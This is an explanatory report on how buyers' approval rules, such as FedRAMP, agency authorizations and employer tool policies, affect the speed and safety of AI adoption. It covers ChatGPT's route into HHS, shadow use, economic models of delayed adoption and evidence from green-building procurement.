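# How Buyers' Approval Rules Affect the Speed and Safety of AI Adoption

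## What a deployment gate is and how its effects can be measured

A deployment gate is an approval that an AI product, or a particular use of it, must receive before people in an organization may use it. Government security programs, purchasing offices, sector regulators, hospital committees and employers' own reviewers make these decisions. Many of them reviewed ordinary software, medical devices or statistical models long before chatbots existed, and have since extended their procedures to cover AI.

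Critics say deployment gates keep useful tools from people who could be working with them. Supporters say gates make AI safer, partly by catching bad products and partly by requiring developers to meet a large customer's conditions to win its business. Both causal claims could be wrong if staff who cannot get a tool approved use it on their own phones.

A deployment gate binds the buyer or user of a model, whereas rules on training or release bind the developer. If a law requires testing before release, for instance, the developer must comply whoever its customers are. The US government's rules for its own AI use are gates. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that binds federal agencies, governs "only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no obligations for the public.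 The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore writes in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that it may ask vendors to act "voluntarily", for instance by updating their documentation or tests. If a use still falls short, the department stops using the tool. The vendor loses a sale but can otherwise carry on as before, so a gate influences the developer only to the extent that the developer cares about losing the sale.

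### One chatbot's route into a federal agency

"Approval" is usually several decisions by different people. The route of OpenAI's ChatGPT into HHS in the summer of 2025 is unusually well documented.

Approval begins with purchasing. On August 5, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide purchases, added ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog with contract terms already set. Without such a listing, an agency would ordinarily spend months negotiating its own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA officials decide what goes into the catalog, and GSA said that, beyond contract terms, it was looking for models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy and freedom from ideological bias. A listing allows an agency to buy the product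 but does not authorize its staff to use it.

The next step is a cloud security review under FedRAMP, a program in GSA. The review covers how a supplier protects data and controls access, and its strictness depends on how much harm a breach could do. FedRAMP's director decides what counts as a FedRAMP authorization. Under OMB's 2024 memorandum on the program (reproduced by FedRAMP), agencies must then presume that the security assessment is adequate unless they can show a need for more or a serious deficiency in the file. On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) put ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations, on a priority list, with approval at the "Low" level planned for early November. The product was approved at the stricter "Moderate" level on April 27, 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

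Even after FedRAMP approves a product, no one at HHS can use it until a senior HHS official issues an authorization to operate. NIST, the federal standards institute, defines this as a management decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency. The official considers the security file, the sensitivity of the data and the agency's needs. The authorization makes a named person inside the government accountable for the risk, whatever the supplier has promised.

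In its privacy assessment of ChatGPT, HHS (2025) rated the system Moderate and planned to offer it across all its divisions. Staff submitted the form on August 28, 2025, and by the next day privacy reviewers at two levels had approved it, with four sign-offs in all. HHS also entered August 29 as the actual or planned date of authorization, eight months before FedRAMP's Moderate approval. An agency can therefore accept the risk on its own assessment before FedRAMP approves a system.

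The form also says that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization", but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that not training on customer data is a standard privacy measure of ChatGPT Enterprise. Unless HHS bought on unusual terms, the statement on the form was a mistake, and it remained there through four sign-offs. An approval date is therefore good evidence of when a gate opened, but not of how careful the review was.

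After reviewing a system, the agency reviews each use of it. OMB treats this review as separate from the authorization to operate, because the same chatbot can be harmless for drafting emails and dangerous for deciding who gets benefits. Accountable officials close to the work accept the risk of each use. The agency's chief AI officer tracks high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, and sets up an independent review of such uses. At HHS, a governance board under the deputy secretary oversees the major decisions. The uses HHS listed for ChatGPT were mostly tasks such as drafting, summarizing and meeting preparation, which would seldom need the high-impact review.

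The remaining gate is staff policy. HHS barred its employees from putting personal or health information, procurement-sensitive material, internal deliberations and several other kinds of data in prompts, so in practice the employee makes the last decision with each prompt. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) lets staff use even free personal accounts for work, provided that the data are not sensitive and no other guidance forbids it. The Federal Aviation Administration's *N 1370.51 Generative AI Tools and Services* requires a user to file a software request and a board to approve the software before deployment, and the vendor's terms often need a further review.

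The approval chain is usually shorter outside government. In a bank, reviewers independent of the requesting team test a model before the business relies on it, a practice known as model risk management. In a hospital, a committee of clinicians, IT staff and compliance officers typically decides, and software that counts as a medical device may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration first. In a private company, security or legal staff often keep a list of permitted tools. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes four employers that did this, allowing only models that had passed internal checks.

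### Delay, diversion and supplier response

A gate can postpone use, move it elsewhere or lead the developer to change something. Each effect calls for its own kind of evidence.

Delay is the time by which a gate postpones use that would otherwise have begun. It is easy to confuse with the availability gap, the time between a product's commercial release and the day a gated buyer may use it. Let R be the release date, A the date of approval and B the date on which the buyer would have started without the gate. Then:

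- availability gap = A − R
- delay = A − B, or zero if B falls after A

If the buyer starts as soon as it is allowed to, the delay cannot be longer than the gap between release and approval, since nobody can start before the release, and it may be much shorter. If a hospital gets approval a year after release but would have had no budget for the first eight months anyway, the gate has delayed it by four months.

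R and A are usually on record. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's account data to follow organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise from January 2024 onward (all five authors work for OpenAI or are its paid contractors). Counting from that month, the availability gap was at least 20 months for HHS, if the planned date held, and almost 28 months for an agency that waited for FedRAMP's Moderate approval. Part of the gap was due to OpenAI, which had to decide when to apply and then assemble its evidence. B appears in none of these documents, so it has to be estimated from a purchase request that sat in a queue, a budget already set aside, or a similar buyer without the gate.

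How much a buyer loses from a delay also depends on when it happens. Chatterji and colleagues found that among organizations that had adopted by June 2025, the amount of text the product generated rose roughly fourfold by March 2026. A buyer delayed during those months lost more use than its date of first login would suggest, assuming its staff's use would have grown similarly.

Diversion is use that a gate moves to another product, another buyer or an unapproved channel instead of preventing it. Detecting it requires looking beyond the gate at sales of the approved substitute, use by buyers with looser rules, and traffic to blocked sites. Using AI tools for work without the organization's approval is called shadow use.

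Whether AI use counts as shadow use depends on the organization's rules, and some reporting gets this wrong. An Interior employee who drafts a public notice on a personal ChatGPT account is following policy. Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, used public ChatGPT while the agency blocked it for others. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) calls this shadow AI, but CISA said that he had a temporary exception. If so, his use was approved, however unwise. An HHS employee who pastes a patient's name into the approved ChatGPT does break a rule, and that may be the more harmful act, but it is not shadow use because the tool is permitted.

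Shadow use is common enough to matter. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals say they use tools their organization has not sanctioned. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, five of the eight software professionals whose companies disallowed generative AI disclosed using it anyway, and some participants used it only on a personal laptop. Eight is a very small sample, and these workers may have had more to gain from the tools than their colleagues. Neither figure measures diversion, because some of these people might have used unapproved tools under any rule. Better evidence would be a rise in shadow use after a gate blocks a tool, or a fall after an approved tool becomes available.

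Supplier response is what a developer changes to pass a gate, either in its general product or in a separate version. The choice matters for safety because a change to the general product reaches every customer, not only the buyer who asked for it. OpenAI responded to FedRAMP mostly with a separate version. The government version has its own address for software requests, tighter access restrictions and fewer features. Its web search, for example, uses stored pages instead of the live web. An agency that already has an ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspace cannot convert it and has to move its users to a new one. FedRAMP's leadership appears to want fewer separate versions. In draft rules from May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) tells agencies to encourage commercial cloud services "without incentivizing government-specific services."

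Here too, it is hard to show that the gate caused a product change. FedRAMP's conditions for its 2025 priority list included single sign-on and access rights based on a person's role. ChatGPT Enterprise already had the required features when FedRAMP listed it, and large companies want them too, so their presence is weak evidence of the gate's influence. A convincing case needs a change that came after the gate required it and that other customers had not asked for. Ideally, the developer would also have stated why it made the change.

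### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare AI use in organizations with strict gates and organizations without them. The trouble is that such a comparison adds two things together:

observed difference = effect of the gate + difference that would have existed anyway

The second term is likely to be large, because organizations with strict gates tend to be big, hold sensitive data, and have cautious managers who might have moved slowly under any rule. Size alone can distort the result, since Chatterji and colleagues found that American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those without it.

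The kind of work people do also affects how much they use AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 40% of employees in finance and 19% in retail used AI frequently, according to Gallup, which notes that such differences often reflect the type of job. The gap is presumably mostly due to the number of people in finance who work at desks. It therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that gates increase AI use, even though banks face some of the most demanding model rules of any industry while retailers face hardly any.

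Some use can also go unobserved. Chatterji and colleagues use account records that cover centrally managed workspaces but not personal accounts. A company whose staff all use ChatGPT privately can therefore count as a non-adopter, and use diverted to personal accounts can't be distinguished from no use.

Surveys can detect private AI use, but people under-report it. *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but respondents put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The two numbers should roughly agree, since respondents and peers belong to the same population. *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, from the University of Chicago, reports that students asked to explain the gap mostly cited shame and the fear of looking incompetent. The true share may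 be below 90%, because people can also overestimate what others do. The survey covered only students, but workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described similar worries about telling colleagues.

Under-reporting is probably more common where AI use is forbidden, which distorts comparisons between employers more than equally common under-reporting would. If half the staff use AI at both a permissive employer and a strict one, but one user in ten denies it at the permissive employer and four in ten deny it at the strict one, a survey would find 45% use at the permissive employer and 30% at the strict one. The strict employer's gate would seem to have cut use by a third even though it had no effect.

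### What a natural experiment adds

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes access for one group but not for a similar group, so users' own caution or enthusiasm does not determine who is affected. Researchers can then subtract the change in the unaffected group's outcomes from the change in the affected group's, a method known as difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups, but it assumes that both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the event.

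Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in 2023 is the best-known case. A regulator imposed it on a supplier, so it was not a buyer's gate, but for programmers it resembled a sudden ban by an employer. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software development, estimates that productivity among users in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The study isolates that week because people could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and every user who did so makes the measured effect smaller. For instance, if a quarter of those affected had regained access at once, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 11.6% among the rest.

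Researchers can also look for signs of evasion over time. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that after the block in Italy, Google searches for VPNs and use of hard-to-detect entry points to the anonymity network Tor increased, and productivity recovered fairly quickly. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), also finds that the effects faded toward the end of its sample period. Neither searches nor Tor connections prove that anyone reached ChatGPT, but together with the recovery they are decent evidence of diversion. A survey at a single moment could hardly have provided that evidence.

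It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary gates. The Italian users suddenly lost a tool they already had, while most gates make people who have never had the tool wait months for it. Approvals that reach agencies at different times are closer to the ordinary case. HHS planned to authorize ChatGPT in August 2025, and an agency that waited for FedRAMP's Moderate approval could not start until April 2026, so researchers could compare the two over those eight months. But the agencies chose their own dates, and those more eager to adopt AI would probably have used more of it anyway.

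## The economics of delaying adoption and of pressure from buyers

Whether an approval rule's delay is worthwhile depends on how safe the tool is as well as how long the delay lasts. Holding back a useful tool for a year does harm if the tool is safe, but may prevent much greater harm if it isn't. Economists have modelled this trade-off for society as a whole, and their conclusions depend heavily on how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

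### Waiting as a way to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a formal case for slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but at some unknown date it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Only sectors that have switched are harmed, and some of them cannot switch back.

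Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. Each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will, so society learns by waiting. In this model, it learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

Before any disaster, society should use the new technology in a sector only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

where:

- Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates
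- α is how well the new technology suits the sector
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back
- δ is the size of the damage, which grows in step with Q_N
- ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. A stuck sector loses everything the old technology would have produced from then on and also suffers damage greater than the new technology's output (the main version of the model assumes δ is at least as large as α). Dividing by ρ − g converts the growing stream of future losses into a present value.

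The case for delay depends mainly on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. When η is positive, the sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

For AI, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, a 50% chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

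In this model, faster growth in the technology's capability favours slower adoption, because damage grows with capability. Raising g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks ρ − g_N from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the present value of permanent damage seven times as large. Where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

The exact number of decades deserves little weight. In the example, both technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters gain almost nothing. With the 2.6% growth rate, the condition implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology instead started out 25% more productive, the least dangerous sectors would switch almost immediately, but full adoption would still take about 34 years.

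Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order.

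That leaves a role for a cruder rule, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below some level of potential damage choose freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind beats no regulation whenever firms bear only part of the damage in every sector. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not the exact damage in each. A buyer that lets staff draft emails with a chatbot but holds back its use in benefit decisions follows the same logic. However, the model assumes that a sector barred from the new technology keeps using the old one, so it leaves out diversion, such as staff turning to personal accounts.

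### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which society can discover a harm in the first period only if people are using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with the "lab learning" in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where learning requires no adoption.

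Suppose first that society can withdraw the technology. Let b be its benefit per period, d the damage per period if it is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if the technology has proved harmless, because otherwise society stops using it.

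Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. Someone who looked only at the first period would adopt if the chance of harm were below 25%. Counting the value of learning raises the limit to about 39%. A planner who put the chance at 33% should therefore adopt, despite expecting a loss in the first period.

If society cannot withdraw the technology, Gans's model also supports much of the case for caution. A planner who expects AI to be beneficial should then adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. A mildly pessimistic planner may still want a little early use to find out whether AI is beneficial. Irreversibility therefore favours caution in both papers, but they differ on whether people must use the technology to learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn and could justify experiments in a few sectors.

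The better assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing before release works where a product behaves in the test much as it will in use, as with drugs and building codes. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. For instance, generative AI in schools might demotivate students by making assessment harder but eventually give them new, personalized ways to learn, and a short trial could easily miss the second effect. Deployment gates face both kinds of problem. A security reviewer can find a missing access control before deployment, but would struggle to predict whether caseworkers will stop checking a chatbot's answers after six months of good ones.

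Gans's planner decides for everyone, but a single hospital or agency can wait and learn from other organizations' mistakes. It can even learn about harms that appear only in use, unless every buyer waits. Gans similarly argues that when other countries benefit from what one country learns, there tends to be too little learning overall.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning it faces. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that the rule with the best guaranteed result, however learning happens, combines a fixed tax on risky research and development with a hard limit on experimentation. The rule is meant for developers, but a buyer could do something similar by running a pilot with a firm cap on users.

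### Whether cautious organizations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations in dangerous fields already adopt AI slowly. They draw on their earlier list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools that estimate the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most of these applications still use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression.

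Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason for slow AI adoption, because complex models can fail in ways that testers don't anticipate. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, often because of regulation.

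The list is decent evidence that adoption is slow but weaker evidence about why. An office with a small dataset might keep using regression under any approval rules, because regression works well enough. The sepsis tool is also mixed evidence, since hospitals adopted it without catching the flaw in whatever review they gave it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, objects that the most aggressive adopters, not the most conservative, determine the speed of adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing without involving the hospital.

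Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that access to a tool is poor evidence of how much people use it, or for what, and that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. This is so far from the other survey's 76% that the two presumably counted different things, and both surveys are too old to describe current use.

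Both sides could be right if formal purchases are slow while personal use is fast. Approval rules would then control only formal purchases, and whether they still do more good than harm would depend on how much AI use shifts to personal use.

### A worked example: when a review pays

A review is worth its cost if

p × c × L > W + K

where p is the chance of a serious fault, c is the chance that the review catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, W is the benefit lost during the wait, and K is the cost of the review itself.

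Suppose a county agency wants a chatbot for its caseworkers. All the numbers here are invented:

- the chance of a serious fault is 10%, and the review would catch it 60% of the time
- catching the fault would avoid a loss of $10 million
- the tool is worth $50,000 a month and the review delays it by six months, so the agency loses $300,000 of benefit
- the review costs $100,000

The left side is 0.10 × 0.60 × $10 million, or $600,000. The right side is $400,000, so the review comes out $200,000 ahead.

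W covers only the delay, which is one part of the availability gap. If the delay were ten months instead of six, the review would only break even.

Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly affects c, the chance that the review catches the fault. If c falls below 40%, the review costs more than it is worth, which could easily happen with a fault that appears only after months of use. The size of the loss, L, matters just as much. If staff used the same chatbot only to draft letters, and the worst likely loss were $2 million, the review would be worth $120,000 and cost $400,000. This supports reviewing dangerous uses closely and letting harmless ones through quickly.

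Suppose some caseworkers use unreviewed tools while they wait. Assume the expected harm from leaked data and bad answers would be $500,000 if all of them did so for the full six months, and proportionally less if fewer did. The middle column of the table subtracts this harm from the $200,000.

| Share of staff the gate moves to unreviewed tools | Net value of the review, counting the harm | Net value, also counting the benefit of those tools |
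|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $148,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $96,000 |
| 60% | −$100,000 | $44,000 |
| 80% | −$200,000 | −$8,000 |

The first calculation leaves out the work that staff get done with unreviewed tools. By that calculation, the review does more harm than good once it moves more than 40% of staff to those tools. The last column includes the benefit of unreviewed tools, assumed to be 80% of the approved tool's. This reduces the loss from waiting, so the review does more harm than good only above about 77%. A fair estimate has to count both the harm and the benefits of shadow use.

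Only use that the gate causes belongs in this calculation, so a survey's overall figure for shadow use can't go straight into the table.

The example also assumes that the agency bears every cost. If half of the $10 million loss fell on its clients, the agency would gain only $300,000 from the review, against costs of $400,000, and might skip it even though the county as a whole would be better off with it. Firms adopt too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model for the same reason. The official who signs the approval may instead be too cautious, since people will blame that official for a disaster but probably not for the hours that staff could have saved.

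### When a developer changes its product

A review can catch faults, but it can do more good if the developer improves the product in order to pass. Whether the developer does so depends on three amounts: the profit from sales that depend on approval (S), the cost of changing the general product (G), and the cost of building and running a separate version for the buyer (V). G includes any business the developer would lose because other customers dislike the change.

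- The developer complies if S is greater than the smaller of G and V.
- Other buyers gain only if G is no greater than V, and only if the change is one they value.

Suppose a buyer's approval is worth $5 million to a developer, and adding the feature the buyer requires would cost $3 million in the general product or $2 million in a separate version. The developer would build the separate version, and its other customers wouldn't get the feature. If a second buyer wanted the same feature but insisted on its own separate version, the two versions would cost $4 million, so changing the general product would be cheaper. Buyers who coordinate their demands can therefore achieve more than their individual purchases would suggest, provided that they don't agree to share one separate version.

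Whether a developer can limit a change to the customers who ask for it also depends on the kind of change. A fix deep in the model may be hard to confine to one customer, because the developer would have to maintain two models. A contract term, such as a promise not to train on a customer's data, costs very little to offer to some customers and not others. Hosting arrangements and removed features fall in between. OpenAI's separate government version of ChatGPT suggests that V was smaller than G for much of what FedRAMP required. Pressure from buyers is therefore most likely to help everyone when they ask for improvements to the model itself, though these may also be the hardest to specify and check.

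### Evidence from green buildings

Direct evidence that public buyers can change a private market comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required environmentally friendly design for municipal buildings but not for private ones. Most of these policies specified LEED, a certification from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. If public buying spreads a standard, private developers in those cities should also have adopted LEED faster.

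Simcoe and Toffel started with 735 cities over the years 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopted the policies were larger, richer and greener than others, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar ownership of the Toyota Prius. They used ownership of the Prius, a hybrid car, as a sign of environmental taste. Each year under a policy was associated with 2.1 additional private buildings registered for LEED, about 30% of the average total of 7.4. Each year was also associated with a rise in the number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam, equal to about 22% of the average, although that estimate is less certain.

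Private registrations rose by less, about 12%, in neighbouring cities without a policy of their own. This increase is useful evidence because those cities' governments had not chosen to go green, and developers there could not have been trying to please local officials.

When Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after, the increase is no longer statistically significant in the cities that adopted the policy, though it still is in neighbouring cities. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to qualify faster before the policies took effect, perhaps because public debate had alerted them, but possibly for unrelated reasons. Public buying probably did help LEED to spread, but these findings make the 30% figure less certain.

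Simcoe and Toffel argue that the policies worked by breaking a deadlock. Developers hesitated to plan green buildings because few architects knew the standard, and architects had little reason to learn it because few developers wanted it. City governments guaranteed demand. Two other explanations fit less well. If the policies had mainly raised awareness, the effect should have been stronger in greener cities. If they had mainly made existing suppliers cheaper, the effect should have been weaker in large cities, where competition was already strong. They found neither pattern.

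Most of the differences between AI and construction make such a spillover harder to achieve. Government is an unusually large customer in construction, paying for 26% of maintenance and repair work in one estimate that Simcoe and Toffel cite. It probably accounts for a much smaller share of a chatbot's sales. LEED was also becoming the dominant standard, and private developers had a reason to want it because certified buildings earned 3% to 5% higher rents. AI buyers ask for many different things, and a safety test that matters to an agency may have no value to a private customer. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings to markets where government is a small buyer.

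Spillover would also take a different route in AI. Green building spread through thousands of local professionals who could use their new skills for any client, whereas a few developers build the leading AI models and can decide centrally who gets an improvement. Spillover could be much faster than in construction if these developers change the general product, but they could also prevent it by building a separate version for government. Outside testers and auditors might be the closest parallel to the LEED professionals, since they could sell private companies the skills they developed for government work.

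Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations and did not measure how much energy the buildings saved. A count of AI developers that had adopted a government's preferred test would have the same weakness, because developers could pass the test without making their models any safer.

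## FedRAMP: security approval for cloud and AI services

OMB created FedRAMP in 2011, as agencies were moving from their own servers to the cloud, so that the government could review a service's security once and every agency could reuse the result. The review became notoriously slow. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been replacing it with a faster one and has prioritized chatbots.

### The older process

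The older process is known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route:

1. A federal agency agrees to sponsor the service, generally because it wants to use it.
2. The supplier adopts a baseline, a set list of controls on matters such as access management and event logging.
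3. The supplier hires an accredited outside assessor, which tests the controls and writes a report.
4. The agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue an authorization to operate. FedRAMP then makes its own check and lists the service on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace.
5. Other agencies reuse the evidence when they decide on their own authorizations, and the assessor returns periodically.

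A supplier could instead apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, but few won approval that way. Twenty-six services joined the first pilot of the new process in 2025, more than the board had handled in its last four years, according to FedRAMP (2025).

In a review of its own record, FedRAMP (2025) estimates that in late 2024 the whole process would take a new supplier two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. FedRAMP's final check alone was taking more than a year. A little over 350 services had finished in 13 years, and nearly 90 were waiting. FedRAMP's new leadership published these figures while promoting the replacement, so it had a reason to make the old process look bad. But suppliers had already complained of similar delays, and in 2023 the Business Software Alliance,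 an industry group, said the review of a new product took 12 to 18 months.

The cost figures are much weaker. GAO asked six agencies and 13 suppliers what an authorization had cost them, and their estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. They had counted costs differently, partly because OMB had never told agencies what to track. Some suppliers clearly paid a great deal, but the estimates can't be used to calculate a typical cost.

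Suppliers told GAO that sponsors were scarce, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to act as sponsors. The sponsor does the first review and every other agency can use the result, so each agency has a reason to let another go first. Gans's model predicts too little learning for the same reason. Several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used, according to a 2024 comment from the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group. Some suppliers unexpectedly lost their sponsors in 2025, as FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged when it proposed a temporary route that didn't require one.

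In 2019 GAO identified 247 cloud services that agencies were using without FedRAMP certification, at least 90 of them at one agency, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019). Agencies and FedRAMP staff blamed the time and cost of certification, and a shortage of certified products that met agencies' needs. In GAO's 2024 report, nine agencies still said they used services that FedRAMP had not authorized. The explanations suggest that at least some of this use was a way around the approval process.

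Suppliers that went through FedRAMP often had to change their products. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found suppliers had to switch encryption methods to meet a federal standard. FedRAMP itself says its requirements in effect forced suppliers to build separate government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was aimed at government, so private customers probably gained little from any security improvements the government demanded.

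### The 20x process

GSA announced the replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Suppliers no longer need a sponsor. According to FedRAMP's description of the two labels, suppliers under 20x must be able to show continuously that their protections work, whereas a Rev5 assessment relies mainly on paperwork and describes the service at one point in time.

The new process centers on Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that a supplier has to demonstrate. To show that administrators' accounts are hard to steal, for example, a supplier under Rev5 might describe in writing how it manages logins, while under 20x it might run a daily automated test to confirm that each of these accounts requires a second form of identification. In the first pilot, an outside assessor checked the supplier's approach. Automated tests can catch a setting that someone changed last week, which an annual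 review could easily miss, but they only catch problems that someone has thought to test for.

The rules for changing a service after approval matter even more for AI. Under the older rules, a supplier had to request permission for a significant change, and the Business Software Alliance said the wait was 4 to 12 months. Under 20x, the supplier notifies its government customers instead. OMB told FedRAMP in 2024 to let suppliers make changes without advance approval. FedRAMP has also begun to offer the same arrangement to services it approved under Rev5.

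In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes. The opening dates in the table come from FedRAMP (2026), and the early November 2026 counts come from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Nearest older level | Opening of 20x applications | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
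| A | None (entry level) | August 3, 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | August 31, 2026 | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | August 31, 2026 | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026 | 0 |

A supplier can apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, a private-sector security audit that many software companies already have. Once the supplier has a federal customer, it gets 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. This lets a small company find out whether any agency wants its product before paying for a fuller review.

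Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, holds the only full Class C certification. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold pilot certifications, granted before FedRAMP issued its final rules in June 2026. Nearly 100 more products have started the process, including some from Anthropic. Certification does not oblige an agency to buy, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over limits on how its models may be used. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications through the older route, Rev5, on June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

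### The priority track for chatbots

FedRAMP opened a faster track for chatbots on August 18, 2025, six days after the council of federal chief information officers (the CIO Council) had urgently asked for one. To qualify, FedRAMP required a service to:

- have features that large organizations need, such as single sign-on and usage analytics
- keep each customer's data separate, so that nothing a model learns from them leaves the customer's environment without permission
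- show demand from at least five major agencies or have a recommendation from the CIO Council
- be on sale through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria concerns how the model behaves. GSA tests models separately.

The track took staff time from FedRAMP's other work. GSA said in its announcement that the focus on authorizing services quickly would affect the timelines of other FedRAMP projects. By December 2025, three AI services had qualified. FedRAMP planned to assess them itself instead of relying on outside assessors, which FedRAMP (2025) said it had never done before.

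### How long agencies waited

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise on August 28, 2023. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists it as certified from January 9, 2026. That certification was presumably at the Low level, because FedRAMP had expected to grant Low that month and the Moderate approval followed in April.

| Product and route | Commercial release | Open to agencies | Availability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
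| ChatGPT Enterprise, first FedRAMP certification | August 28, 2023 | January 9, 2026 | 28 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Moderate level | August 28, 2023 | April 27, 2026 | 32 months |
| ChatGPT Gov, through Microsoft's cloud | August 28, 2023 (ChatGPT Enterprise) | January 28, 2025 (announcement) | 17 months |
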